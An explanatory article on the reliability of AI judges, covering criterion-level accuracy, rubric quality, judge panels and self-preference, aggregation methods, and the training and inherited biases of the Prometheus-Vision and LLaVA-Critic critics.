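The best judge, o4-mini, got every criterion right on a third of these tasks. This is a strict measure, because each task has an average of 3.3 criteria. A judge that was right 70% of the time on each criterion, with independent errors, would get them all right on about 30% of tasks.

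Conflict matching is more informative. If its errors were independent, o4-mini would have matched about 49% of the conflicts. It matched 43%, which suggests a mild tendency to favour one response throughout. This tendency is strong in the small models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B detected fewer trade-offs than random guessing would have, and UnifiedReward detected only one in six.

The tendency also explains why all three critics roughly doubled the pluralistic accuracy of the model they started from. Human preferences did not conflict on 31% of the open-ended tasks, so a judge that picked one winner at random and named it for every criterion would score about 16%, only slightly below the critics' 18%.

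Xiong and colleagues conclude that training on overall verdicts improves visual grounding but does not carry over to separate criteria. The grounding criterion covers whether a response refers to visible elements and builds on them. On this criterion, the three critics' accuracy was between 52.2% and 60.7% on open-ended tasks, compared with 51.7% for the original model, and between 53.1% and 64.2% on reasoning tasks, compared with 46.9%. Accuracy on factuality, which covers whether the details are true, did not improve in the same way. On reasoning tasks, it fell from the original model's 55.2% to between 46.6% and 51.7%, although a handful of verdicts could account for much of that drop.

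Adding a factuality criterion will not correct informativeness bias if the judge prefers a response for its rich detail and then also rates it as more factual. It will only make the biased verdict look better supported. A developer can check for this by giving the judge pairs in which the more detailed response is less accurate, and seeing whether its verdicts on completeness and factuality ever differ.

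Larger models did better, especially on reasoning tasks, where o4-mini reached 53.2% pluralistic accuracy and matched 65.8% of conflicts. Their strengths also varied by criterion. On open-ended tasks, GPT-4o was the best judge of expressiveness (76.2%) but scored 65.8% on factuality, while GPT-5 scored 58.6% on expressiveness and 75.7% on factuality.

Two features of the benchmark limit these results. Xiong and colleagues removed pairs on which three strong judges agreed, so the remaining pairs are harder than usual. They also kept mostly responses of similar length, so length bias had little chance to appear. GPT-5 is among the newest models they tested, and later models may be better at judging each criterion separately.

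### Rubrics that mislead the judge

The rubrics that lowered UnifiedReward-SFT's score by 17 points have a parallel in research on text. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) tested two text-only judges on pairs in which the worse response had the more attractive style. For each pair, the model underlying the judge wrote five rubrics, each with a checklist of yes-or-no questions, and GPT-5 rated their quality from 1 to 5. The table shows the judges' accuracy on 300 pairs that had at least one good rubric (rated 4 or 5) and one poor one (rated 1 or 2).

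| Text-only judge | No rubric | Random rubric | Good rubric | Poor rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B | 50.3% | 48.3% | 58.5% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 62.4% | 74.7% | 49.3% |

Random rubrics made little difference to accuracy, and in a separate test most self-written rubrics barely changed the judge's confidence in the correct response. The gap between good and poor rubrics probably overstates what a developer could gain by choosing carefully, because GPT-5 rated each rubric partly on how well it separated the preferred response from the rejected one. A developer judging new responses does not know which one is correct, so cannot use that criterion.

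Self-written rubrics can also make a judge worse on average. On three general text benchmarks in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a judge scored 87.0 without a rubric and 78.5 with its own rubrics. The paper attributes the drop to the written criteria replacing the judge's overall impression, which was already a good guide on these benchmarks, with something less precise.

Kawabata and Sugawara respond by training a judge to reject bad rubrics. The training data comes from measuring how each rubric changes the judge's confidence in the correct response:

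margin = log(probability of the correct response) − log(probability of the wrong response)

Suppose the judge gives the correct response a probability of 60% without a rubric, which is a margin of 0.41. A rubric that raises the probability to 80% gives a margin of 1.39 and counts as helpful. One that lowers it to 45% gives a margin of −0.20 and counts as misleading, because the judge now picks the wrong response. A rubric that lowers it to 55% counts as neither, because the judge still picks the correct response, but by a smaller margin.

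The method keeps the most helpful and the most misleading of 16 rubrics per pair. One model learns from these examples to write rubrics like the helpful ones. The judge learns to label each rubric as helpful or misleading before it gives a verdict. In use, it follows the rubric if it labels it helpful, and judges again without a rubric if it doesn't.

Across four text benchmarks, C2 raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 58.3% for Tulu3 and from 74.7% to 78.5% for Qwen3, compared with judges trained on the same preferences without rubrics. Qwen3 gained most on RM-Bench, which controls for length and formatting, rising from 81.3% to 87.8%. This is indirect evidence that C2 reduces the influence of style, although Tulu3 gained less than a point there. C2 uses about 2.5 times as many tokens as ordinary judging, but it still scored about 2 to 3 points higher than a majority vote of ordinary judgments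 with the same token budget.

The ability to reject a rubric matters most when many rubrics are poor. As the share of poor rubrics rose from one in ten to nine in ten, the accuracy of the ordinary Qwen3 judge fell from 73% to 52%, while that of the C2 version fell only from 76% to 70%. A weaker judge, such as Tulu3, is worse at telling good rubrics from poor ones. When nine rubrics in ten were good, the ordinary Tulu3 judge reached 53% accuracy and the C2 version 51%, apparently because C2 sometimes rejected rubrics that would have helped.

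## Do panels of judges cancel each other's biases?

A panel reduces a bias that only some of its members have, but not one that they all share. It can therefore dilute self-preference. Koyama and colleagues found that a panel of five multimodal judges favoured its members' captions far less than the members did when judging alone. But if every member overlooks a missing image, as most judges do, the panel will overlook it too. Some evaluation frameworks already use panels to reduce individual bias, such as *A Progressive Evaluation Framework for Multicultural Analysis of Story Visualization* (2025), which combines judges from three model families.

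### What averaging removes

Suppose n judges score the same responses. Each score is the response's true quality, plus the judge's bias, plus a random error with variance s². If r is the correlation between any two judges' errors, the average of the n scores has

error variance = s² × ( r + (1 − r)/n )

bias = average of the n biases

The first formula comes from adding n variances of s² each and n(n − 1) covariances of rs² each, then dividing by n². If the errors are independent (r = 0), averaging five judges cuts the variance to a fifth. If r is 0.4, averaging five judges leaves 52% of a single judge's variance, and adding more judges cannot reduce it below 40%.

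A panel reduces a bias only if some of its judges don't share it. If one judge in five favours a model by d points and the others are neutral, the panel's average favours that model by d/5. The bias rises to 3d/5 if three judges share it, and to d if all five do.

Majority voting works a little differently. Suppose five judges compare two equally good responses, A and B. If one judge always votes for A and the other four vote at random, A wins about 69% of the time, because it needs only two of the other four votes. If three judges always vote for A, A wins every time. But a single biased vote doesn't change the result when the other four judges agree that B is better.

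### How independent are different judges?

Judges from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine text judges from seven model families a task with 100 human labels per item, which was to decide how one sentence relates to another. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. The number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

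effective number = n / ( 1 + (n − 1) r )

which comes to about 2.2 for the nine judges. The first five judges already provided 1.96. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time.

Across three datasets, the panel's accuracy was 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7%, while its best member scored 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2%. This comparison favors the single judge, because Kohli needed the human labels to identify the best one. It was Qwen3-32B on the first dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second, so a developer without labels could easily have picked the wrong judge. Even with access to the correct answers, more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

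Multimodal judges can also make the same mistakes because many share a vision encoder, the component that turns an image into input for the language model. Four of the 12 models that Koyama and colleagues tested use the same version of the CLIP encoder. If that encoder misses a detail, all four models will probably miss it too.

### How Philautia-Eval measures self-preference

Koyama and colleagues call their method Philautia-Eval, after a Greek word for self-love. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 10 open models each wrote a one-sentence caption for 4,500 photographs. All 12 models then scored all 54,000 captions from 0 to 100, once with human-written captions for reference and once without. The researchers rescaled the resulting 1.296 million scores to run from 0 to 1.

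Averaging over the photographs gives a 12-by-12 matrix, with a row for each caption writer and a column for each judge. These raw averages can't reveal self-preference, because some judges are stricter than others and some models write better captions. DeepSeek-VL2's scores averaged 0.82 and Molmo's 0.49, so a score of 0.80 would be slightly below average for DeepSeek-VL2 but very high for Molmo. Philautia-Eval corrects for both differences:

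1. For each judge, it subtracts the judge's average score and divides by the standard deviation of the judge's scores. This removes differences in strictness.
2. For each caption writer, it takes the 12 adjusted scores, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. This removes differences in quality, as far as the 12 judges can measure it.

A model's self-preference score compares its rating of its own captions with the average judge's rating, after correcting for strictness. A score of 1 means the model rated them one standard deviation higher.

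All 12 models had positive scores, both with and without reference captions. Without references, the scores ranged from 0.86 for Molmo to 3.03 for InternVL2.5. Adding references changed the scores a lot, lowering GPT-4o's from 1.08 to 0.55 but raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 1.84 to 2.64. In one example, Gemini described some wood as beehives and added a beekeeper who wasn't there. Most judges gave this caption a lower score than usual, but Gemini gave it full marks.

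These scores measure how far a judge stands out from the others, not how many points it adds. With 12 judges, no score can exceed about 3.3 (the square root of 11). A judge gets close to that limit whenever the other 11 nearly agree, even if its own rating is only slightly higher than theirs. InternVL2.5's score of 3.03 therefore doesn't mean it inflates its ratings of its own captions three times as much as GPT-4o does. The method also misses any bias that all 12 judges share, because the second step subtracts it along with quality.

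### Related models favour each other

A five-judge panel dilutes one judge's self-preference to a fifth only if the other four judges are neutral towards that judge's model, and related models often aren't. Qwen2.5-VL, Molmo, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision, four of the 12 models, build on Qwen language models. Koyama and colleagues found that nine of the 12 scores measuring how these four models rate one another were positive, meaning the judge favoured the other model. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured two later LLaVA models, which reuse parts of its training pipeline.

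Choosing judges from different companies doesn't fully solve this problem. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 strongly favoured each other. Koyama and colleagues could not determine why, because companies don't disclose enough about their models' training data and design.

The evidence that judges favor their own model family is stronger for text judges. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four open model families and never let a model judge its own outputs. Each family's responses received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in the same family than from the other three judges. Changing the panel's make-up altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a panel that balanced the families. Developers should therefore exclude both the model being judged and other models from its family from the panel.

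Familiarity may explain much of judges' preference for responses from their own model family. On average, judges assigned about twice as much probability to each token of these responses as to each token of responses from other families. Controlling for this difference reduced the preference by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity caused it.

The four judges in the same experiment shared a bias toward the response shown first, which won 77.8% of comparisons across the panel. Averaging their judgments would preserve this bias, whereas showing each pair in both orders balances it out.

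### How well the Pomms panel works

Koyama and colleagues also built a panel called Pomms, which takes a weighted average of its members' scores. They added models one at a time and fitted the weights to 26,382 human ratings from Nebula, a dataset of image captions. The table shows the results when the judges were not given reference captions. Agreement with humans is a rank correlation (Kendall's τ-b) multiplied by 100, so 100 would mean the judge and the humans put the captions in the same order.

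| Judge or panel | Self-preference score | Agreement on Nebula | Agreement on Flickr8k-Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 1.08 | 56.1 | 61.5 |
| GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 | 1.31 | 56.4 | 61.5 |
| + Eagle2 | 0.45 | 56.6 | 62.7 |
| + LLaVA-OneVision | −0.19 | 56.6 | 60.6 |
| + DeepSeek-VL2 | 0.15 | 56.4 | 59.0 |
| + Qwen2.5-VL | 0.52 | 57.0 | 59.6 |
| + Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.42 | 57.0 | 59.6 |

The two-model panel was more biased than GPT-4o alone, presumably because InternVL2.5 had the strongest self-preference of all 12 models. Koyama and colleagues then focused on the five-model panel because its score of 0.15 was the closest to zero.

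That choice makes the result look better than it should, because they picked the panel using the same captions and scores they used to report its bias. The bias doesn't fall steadily as the panel grows, so the 0.15 is probably low partly because these particular models' preferences happened to cancel. Ignoring signs, the bias of the five panels with three or more members averages 0.35, which is a better estimate of how biased such a panel would be on new captions. This would still be only a third of GPT-4o's 1.08. A fairer test would choose the panel using some caption writers and measure its bias on others.

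The five-model panel also agreed less with humans on Flickr8k-Expert, where its correlation was 59.0 compared with 61.5 for GPT-4o. It did slightly better than GPT-4o on Nebula, but its weights came from Nebula ratings, so Flickr8k-Expert is the better test. The three-model panel looks like a better compromise, with a correlation of 62.7 and a bias of 0.45, though choosing it from this table would mean using the same results to select the panel and to evaluate it.

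It is also unclear what the 0.15 measures. The paper's appendix adds the panel to the matrix as an extra judge and standardises again to get the panel's preference for each of the 12 caption writers. The appendix doesn't give a formula for combining these preferences into one number. Their plain average is 0.07 for the panel's own members and 0.06 for all 12 models. Positive and negative preferences can cancel in these averages.

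The panel's preferences for individual models range from −0.90 for LLaVA-OneVision, a panel member, to 0.67 for both DeepSeek-VL2 and Qwen2.5-VL. Ignoring signs, the panel's preferences for its five members average 0.43, while the members' preferences for themselves average 1.80. The panel is therefore about a quarter as biased as its members, close to the fifth expected from the arithmetic. The two largest positive preferences also fit the pattern among related models. DeepSeek-VL2 is on the panel with GPT-4o, which favours it. Qwen2.5-VL isn't on the panel, but Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision are, and both build on Qwen.

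### Averages, medians and faulty judges

When a panel takes a plain average of its judges' scores, each judge's failure affects the result. Suppose two judges give a response 4 out of 5, but the software can't read the third judge's output and records a 0. The average drops to 2.7, while the median stays at 4.

*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) proposes a version of the median for text judges that score several qualities at once, such as helpfulness and correctness. It treats each judge's scores as a point and finds the location with the smallest total distance to all the points, known as the geometric median. For a single score, this is the ordinary median.

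One test of the geometric median replaced 30% of the judges' verdicts with random combinations of the lowest and highest possible scores. On a dataset scored from 0 to 4, one three-judge panel had a typical error of 1.18 points with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. Without the tampering, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% larger than the mean's. The tampering was far more severe than natural failures, since the judges' output on that dataset was unreadable only 0.59% of the time.

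Bias also affects a panel's median score differently from its mean. The next table assumes that some judges on a five-judge panel favour a model by d points and that the judges otherwise agree.

| Judges who favour the model | Bias of the mean | Bias of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | d/5 | 0 |
| 2 of 5 | 2d/5 | 0 |
| 3 of 5 | 3d/5 | d |
| 5 of 5 | d | d |

The median removes self-preference completely if only one or two panel members are related to the model they are judging, but it makes the bias worse if most members are. Acharya and colleagues prove a guarantee for the geometric median that also requires most judges to be sound, so it no longer holds if two judges in a panel of three are faulty.

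### One judge with many prompts

A developer can also ask one model the same question in several ways and combine the answers. Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, did this with GPT-4o, which had to choose the better of two generated images. Their method allows for the possibility that different images need different prompts. It groups images by visual similarity and learns a set of prompt weights for each group from 5 to 50 human preferences. A new verdict is then

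P(A is better) = sum over groups of P(group) × [ sum over prompts of weight × P(A is better, given the prompt) ]

where the weight depends on both the prompt and the group. Training gives more weight to prompts that make the human choice look likely, but it also spreads the weights out unless one prompt is clearly best. In one group, which contained pictures of fields and skies, the prompt with the most weight told GPT-4o to judge as a landscape artist.

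The table shows results with ten prompts and 20 human preferences. Calibration error is the average gap between the judge's confidence and how often it is right. The last column comes from a separate bias test, in which both images match the same caption but show people who differ in age, gender or background. If the images are equally good, an unbiased judge should have a confidence of 0.5.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Confidence in the bias test |
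|---|---|---|---|
| One random prompt | 66.7% | 0.260 | 0.839 |
| Best single prompt | 81.2% | 0.127 | 0.831 |
| Plain average of the prompts | 80.4% | 0.142 | 0.656 |
| Prompt weights for each image group | 82.0% | 0.091 | 0.705 |

The weighted method was the most accurate and the best calibrated, but the plain average did better on the bias test. This could be because Slyman and colleagues learned the weights for that test from pairs in which one image was deliberately damaged. Learning from such pairs gives more weight to prompts that make the judge confident.

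Adding more prompts soon stopped helping. The plain average's confidence in the bias test was 0.683 with five prompts, 0.656 with ten and 0.654 with 20. Averaging would produce this kind of plateau if GPT-4o had the same preference under every prompt, though some images in the test may also have been better than others. Combining prompts can remove biases that come from a prompt's wording, but only another model can offset a bias that GPT-4o shows with every wording.

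### When judges read each other's verdicts

Judges can also influence one another before the final verdict. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?*, had several models review answers to questions about videos. GPT-4o then read the reviews alongside the video and the answer, and gave a final score from 1 to 5. The next table shows agreement with a reference judgment, averaged over 11 question categories. Agreement is weighted kappa times 100, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

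| Final judge | Agreement |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 40.7 |
| GPT-4o with all the reviews | 23.3 |
| GPT-4o with reviews from the most reliable judges | 29.5 |

Reading all the reviews made GPT-4o worse in every category. Choosing the more reliable reviewers for each category helped in six of them, raising average agreement from 30.8 to 42.1, still below the 47.0 GPT-4o reached alone. In the other five, agreement was the same as with all the reviews.

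The reference judgment came from a debate between text-only versions of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, which were given the model answers but not the video. There were no human raters. GPT-4o may therefore agree with the reference partly because it helped produce it, although this wouldn't explain why the reviews lowered its agreement so much.

Some reviewers were very poor judges. On a second dataset, Video-LLaVA gave 3,917 of 4,000 answers a score of 4. In a plain average, a judge that gave every answer a 4 would pull all the scores towards 4 without changing their order. GPT-4o, however, may treat a favourable review as evidence that the answer is good. The study by Liu and Zhang is therefore a stronger argument against showing unreliable reviews to a good judge than against averaging.

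Debate between judges carries a similar risk. In the text-only study *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one model score two responses and another criticise its verdict. They encouraged the critic to disagree, and the judge could revise its scores over three rounds. They then repeated the process after swapping the order of the responses, lengthening one, claiming that most people preferred one, or telling the judges to reason through the task first, and counted how often the verdict stayed the same.

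Consistency fell after the first round for every pair of models, and further rounds did little to restore it. When DeepSeek-V3 debated a copy of itself, the share of verdicts that stayed the same after a swap fell from 82.1% to 71.5%, and was 71.7% after the third round. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. However, their measure mixes bias with random error, as the flip rate does. Extra randomness would also lower consistency on all four tests, as happened here.

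They also tested a final judge that read independent verdicts from up to four models, much as GPT-4o did in the video study. Overall consistency stayed within about 2% of a single judge's. With all four verdicts, GPT-4o mini's consistency after a swap rose from 79.3% to 85.4% on one of the two benchmarks. This method may have avoided the losses in the video study because all four models were reasonably capable judges.

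Debate worked better when the critic had no position bias. Ma and colleagues used a critic modified internally so that the order of the responses could not affect it. In three of four tests, the judge's consistency when the responses were swapped was 0.7 to 3.8 points higher by the third round than when it judged alone. In the fourth test, it was 3.5 points lower.

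## How were Prometheus-Vision and LLaVA-Critic trained?

A developer can also fine-tune a single model to judge, instead of combining general models into a panel. Prometheus-Vision and LLaVA-Critic, both from 2024, were among the first open multimodal critic models. Both learned mainly by imitating OpenAI's GPT-4V or GPT-4o. This made them cheap substitutes for those models, but they may also have picked up the same biases.

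Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) designed Prometheus-Vision to follow any rubric the user supplies, however specialised. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed LLaVA-Critic as a generalist that could replace GPT models in many existing evaluations, each with its own instructions and scale.

| | Prometheus-Vision | LLaVA-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Scores one response from 1 to 5, using the user's rubric | Scores one response or compares two, under many kinds of instructions |
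| Training examples | 150,000 | 113,000 |
| Images | 5,000 | 46,000 |
| Source of scores and preferences | GPT-4V | GPT-4o and GPT-4V, plus human preferences for about 13% of examples |
| Source of written reasons | GPT-4V | GPT-4o |
| Base model | LLaVA-1.5 (7B and 13B) | LLaVA-OneVision (7B and 72B) |

### Building the Perception Collection

Lee and colleagues called their training data the Perception Collection. They took 5,000 images from a photograph dataset and a set of exam questions, then built the examples in four steps:

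1. The researchers wrote 50 detailed rubrics by hand.
2. GPT-4V used these as models to write three new rubrics for each image, 15,000 in all. It also checked each rubric against the image and rewrote those that didn't fit.
3. For each rubric, GPT-4V wrote two instructions, each with a reference answer that deserved a 5.
4. For each instruction, GPT-4V wrote five responses, one for each score from 1 to 5, and feedback explaining each score.

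A training example gives the critic an image, an instruction, a response, a rubric and a reference answer. The rubric describes what each score from 1 to 5 means. The critic learns to write feedback and then give a score. In one example, the instruction is to analyse a living room, and the rubric is based on whether the response covers colour coordination, layout and lighting. The response mentions the bright windows and the furniture but not how the colours work together, so it gets a 2.

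The score for each training example was chosen before the response was written. For example, GPT-4V was told to write a response worth a 2, and the critic then learned to give that response a 2. This produced exactly 30,000 examples of each score, which should discourage the critic from giving almost everything a 4. But if a response meant to be worth a 2 deserved a 4, the critic learned from a wrong label.

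In their published prompts, Lee and colleagues told GPT-4V to make each reference answer as detailed as possible, unless the rubric was about brevity, and to write "how a well-prompted GPT-4 would normally answer". The critic learned to treat these answers as excellent. The weaker responses had to be as long as the reference so that length could not predict the score, which is a sensible defence against length bias. However, the level of detail could still predict the score, so the data may have taught the critic informativeness bias.

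### How well Prometheus-Vision agrees with people and GPT-4V

LLaVA-1.5 has a vision encoder, a language model and a small network that connects them. Lee and colleagues trained only the connecting network, for one pass through the data. Training could therefore change how the encoder's image features are converted into input for the language model, but not the features themselves or the language model.

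Prometheus-Vision compared its critic's scores with human scores on 45 items and with GPT-4V's scores on 3,560. The table gives the Pearson correlations. The last column shows the correlation between GPT-4V's scores from different runs, which is roughly the highest that a model trained to copy GPT-4V could reach.

| Benchmark | 13B critic with humans | Untrained 13B model with GPT-4V | 7B critic with GPT-4V | 13B critic with GPT-4V | GPT-4V with itself |
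|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench | 0.64 | −0.01 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| VisIT-Bench | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Perception-Bench | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| OKVQA | – | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| VQAv2 | – | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| TextVQA | – | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| COCO-Captions | – | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| NoCaps | – | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

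Prometheus-Vision agreed with GPT-4V most on LLaVA-Bench and on Perception-Bench, which Lee and colleagues built in the same way as the training data. It agreed less on the three question-answering benchmarks, where answers are much shorter than in training. On VisIT-Bench, which has more charts and diagrams, the 13B critic did slightly worse than the same model before critic training. Giving a 7B critic the text extracted from each image by separate software did not fix the problem.

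The human comparison used only 15 items per benchmark, so a correlation of 0.64 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.9. Across all 45 items, Prometheus-Vision reached 0.67, compared with 0.77 for GPT-4V. Text-only GPT-4 reached 0.73 from a caption, so a judge could do well on these items without seeing the image.

The critic also depended heavily on the reference answer. Lee and colleagues retrained the 7B version, leaving out a different component each time, and measured its average correlation with GPT-4V on the first three benchmarks. The correlation was 0.59 for the full version, 0.47 without the rubric, 0.38 without the written feedback, and 0.25 without the reference answer. Since GPT-4V wrote the reference answers for these benchmarks, a critic that relies on them may give a response a lower score only because it differs from GPT-4V's answer.

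### Two tests for bias in Prometheus-Vision

To look for length bias, Lee and colleagues plotted the lengths of GPT-4V's responses at each score given by Prometheus-Vision and by GPT-4V itself. Higher-scoring responses were not consistently longer with either judge, so the researchers concluded that neither had length bias.

This is weak evidence, because a preference for longer responses could go unnoticed if those responses happened to be worse. The plot showed no length bias in GPT-4V, but GPT-4V did show it when Chen and colleagues padded answers. The plot could easily have missed the same bias in a critic trained to imitate GPT-4V. Lee and colleagues also credit the rubrics and written feedback with reducing length bias, but the experiments that removed these components measured only agreement with GPT-4V.

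Their second test checked for favouritism. Prometheus-Vision and GPT-4V each scored five models on two benchmarks. Both gave GPT-4V the highest average, and their averages for it differed by at most 0.04 points. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the critic inherited a preference for GPT-4V or whether GPT-4V was the best of the five. Human scores for the same responses would have helped separate the two explanations.

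### The 113,000 examples behind LLaVA-Critic

LLaVA-Critic's training data has a pointwise part and a pairwise part. For the 73,000 pointwise examples, Xiong and colleagues took questions and images from eight public datasets, which include everyday photographs, text-heavy images and medical scans. The responses came mainly from a collection of outputs by 12 models. GPT-4o gave each response a score and a justification, using grading prompts from seven benchmarks that already used GPT models as judges. Xiong and colleagues adjusted some of these prompts to focus on the image.

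The 40,000 pairwise examples have more varied sources:

| Source of the preference | Pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4V ratings, clear difference between the responses | 20,000 |
| GPT-4V ratings, tied on all three dimensions | 5,000 |
| Human preferences | 9,400 |
| Human corrections, with the corrected response preferred | 5,700 |

GPT-4o wrote the reasons for every preference, including those from human annotators. In one pair, the first response describes a toy-sized park train with six cars, and the second describes it with four. The label favours the second response, and the written reason is that its count is correct.

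Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision for one pass over all of this data, training it to reproduce both the judgments and the reasons. They spread the pairwise examples over 30 prompt templates, some with detailed criteria and some with almost none. This variety made LLaVA-Critic more flexible than Prometheus-Vision, which could not follow pairwise instructions when Xiong and colleagues tested it.

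### Agreement with GPT-4o and with people

The next table shows each base model before and after critic training. The "2024 benchmark" is the one by Chen and colleagues, and the accuracy figures exclude ties.

| Measure | 7B model | 72B model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with GPT-4o's scores | 0.36 → 0.73 | 0.63 → 0.75 | – |
| Accuracy against human votes, WildVision Arena | 64.0% → 72.2% | 70.8% → 73.6% | 73.4% |
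| Correlation with human scores, 2024 benchmark | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.29 → 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Accuracy against human preferences, 2024 benchmark | 55.0% → 68.9% | 70.1% → 71.5% | 73.6% |

The first row is the easiest test because the training data used grading prompts from six of its seven benchmarks, and GPT-4o had scored those training examples too. Only the 2024 benchmark used tasks and prompts that were new to the critic. On that benchmark, training greatly improved the small model's pairwise accuracy but raised the large model's by only 1.4 points.

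Some of LLaVA-Critic's lead over Prometheus-Vision comes from its newer base model. When Xiong and colleagues trained the older LLaVA-1.5-7B on their own data, its correlation with human scores on the 2024 benchmark rose from 0.158 to 0.228. Prometheus-Vision, built on the same older model, reached 0.213.

An earlier version of the 7B critic, trained on 53,000 examples from fewer sources, reached a correlation of 0.712 with GPT-4o, compared with 0.732 for the version trained on the full dataset. About half the data therefore produced about 95% of the gain in correlation. The full dataset helped more on WildVision Arena, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 72.2%. Because the full dataset was also more varied, the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of variety.

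Increasing LLaVA-Critic's size from 7B to 72B parameters raised its correlation with human scores from 0.31 to 0.39, but only slightly raised its correlation with GPT-4o, its teacher.

Xiong and colleagues also varied the kind of training data. On the 2024 benchmark, the 7B critic's pairwise accuracy was 66.4% when trained only on pointwise examples, 65.9% when trained only on pairwise ones and 68.9% when trained on both. The critic therefore learned to compare responses about as well from pointwise examples as from pairwise ones.

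### LLaVA-Critic as a reward signal

Xiong and colleagues next used the critic to train other models with DPO (direct preference optimisation), a method that trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The model being trained writes five answers to each question. The critic compares every pair in both orders, which makes 20 comparisons, and each answer *i* earns

reward of *i* = sum of a(*k*, *i*) − sum of a(*i*, *k*), over the other four answers *k*

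where a(*k*, *i*) is the critic's score for answer *i* relative to answer *k* when *k* comes first. The answers with the highest and lowest rewards form the training pair. The model trains on these pairs, writes new answers and repeats the process, for three rounds in all.

This formula cancels a simple position bias. If the critic adds b points to whichever answer comes second, the bonus is added to the reward four times and subtracted four times. The formula doesn't reduce length or informativeness bias, because a longer answer gets its bonus in both orders, which raises its reward just as real quality would.

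The table shows LLaVA-OneVision-7B before and after three rounds with different sources of reward. LLaVA-RLHF's reward model learned from human preferences.

| Benchmark | Before | Untrained LLaVA-OneVision-7B as judge | LLaVA-RLHF reward model | LLaVA-Critic-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-in-the-Wild | 90.7 | 98.6 | 97.5 | 100.3 |
| LLaVA-Wilder | 67.8 | 70.9 | 70.3 | 71.6 |
| WildVision-Bench | 54.0 | 66.6 | 64.1 | 67.3 |
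| LiveBench | 77.1 | 84.0 | 83.1 | 84.5 |
| Video captions | 3.75 | 3.77 | 3.84 | 3.87 |
| MMHal-Bench (hallucination) | 3.19 | 3.79 | 4.01 | 3.91 |

The gains are large, but most of them did not require a trained critic. On WildVision-Bench, the model improved by 12.6 points when a version of itself without critic training served as judge, and by 13.3 points with LLaVA-Critic. The reward model trained on human feedback gave the best results on hallucination. Using GPT-4o to provide the reward gave results close to LLaVA-Critic's, at an estimated cost of $690 for the three rounds.

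Much of the improvement could also be stylistic. GPT models grade all six of these benchmarks, and LLaVA-Critic learned from the grading prompts of four of them. On benchmarks with fixed answers, the model's scores hardly changed, going from 80.8 to 80.3 on MMBench and from 61.7 to 62.3 on MMStar. The 72B model also gained 18.3 points on WildVision-Bench while its MMBench score fell from 85.9 to 85.4. In the one before-and-after example that Xiong and colleagues print, the new answer is about twice as long. But this kind of preference training may do little for fixed-answer tests even when it works, so the flat scores don't prove that the gains were only stylistic.

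In a separate comparison on the older LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-Critic raised the MMHal-Bench score from 1.94 to 2.07. RLAIF-V, whose reward comes from checking claims one by one, raised it to 3.04, though it used more than three times as many prompts and lowered scores on several general benchmarks.

### How a critic inherits its teacher's bias

High agreement with a proprietary judge is a good result only if that judge is right. Suppose the proprietary judge used as the teacher gets 25 of 100 pairs wrong, always by choosing the more detailed answer. A critic that copies every verdict will agree with the teacher 100% of the time and with humans 75% of the time. Another critic gets only 20 pairs wrong, all of them pairs the teacher got right, so it agrees with humans 80% of the time and with the teacher just 55%. Ranking the critics by agreement with the teacher would put the less accurate one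 first.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) demonstrated one such inherited bias in text judges in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They call it teacher preference bias, meaning that the trained judge picks the teacher's own responses far more often than their quality justifies. They fine-tuned the small model Mistral-7B on either GPT-4's or GPT-3.5's judgments of the same response pairs. They then tested it on pairs in which GPT-4 had written a deliberately flawed response and another model had written a better one.

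| Text judge | Accuracy on MT-Bench | Accuracy on Chatbot Arena | Accuracy when GPT-4 wrote the worse response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 57.1% | 46.2% | 32.2% |
| Trained on GPT-3.5's judgments | 69.5% | 56.5% | 26.9% |
| Trained on GPT-4's judgments | 70.0% | 58.3% | 18.2% |
| Trained on GPT-4's judgments after correction | 71.5% | 59.8% | 39.1% |

GPT-4 was the slightly better teacher on the two ordinary benchmarks, which use human preferences, but clearly the worse one on the bias test. The untrained model scored 32.2% on the bias test, which shows that its pairs are misleading for any judge, so the useful comparison is between the two teachers.

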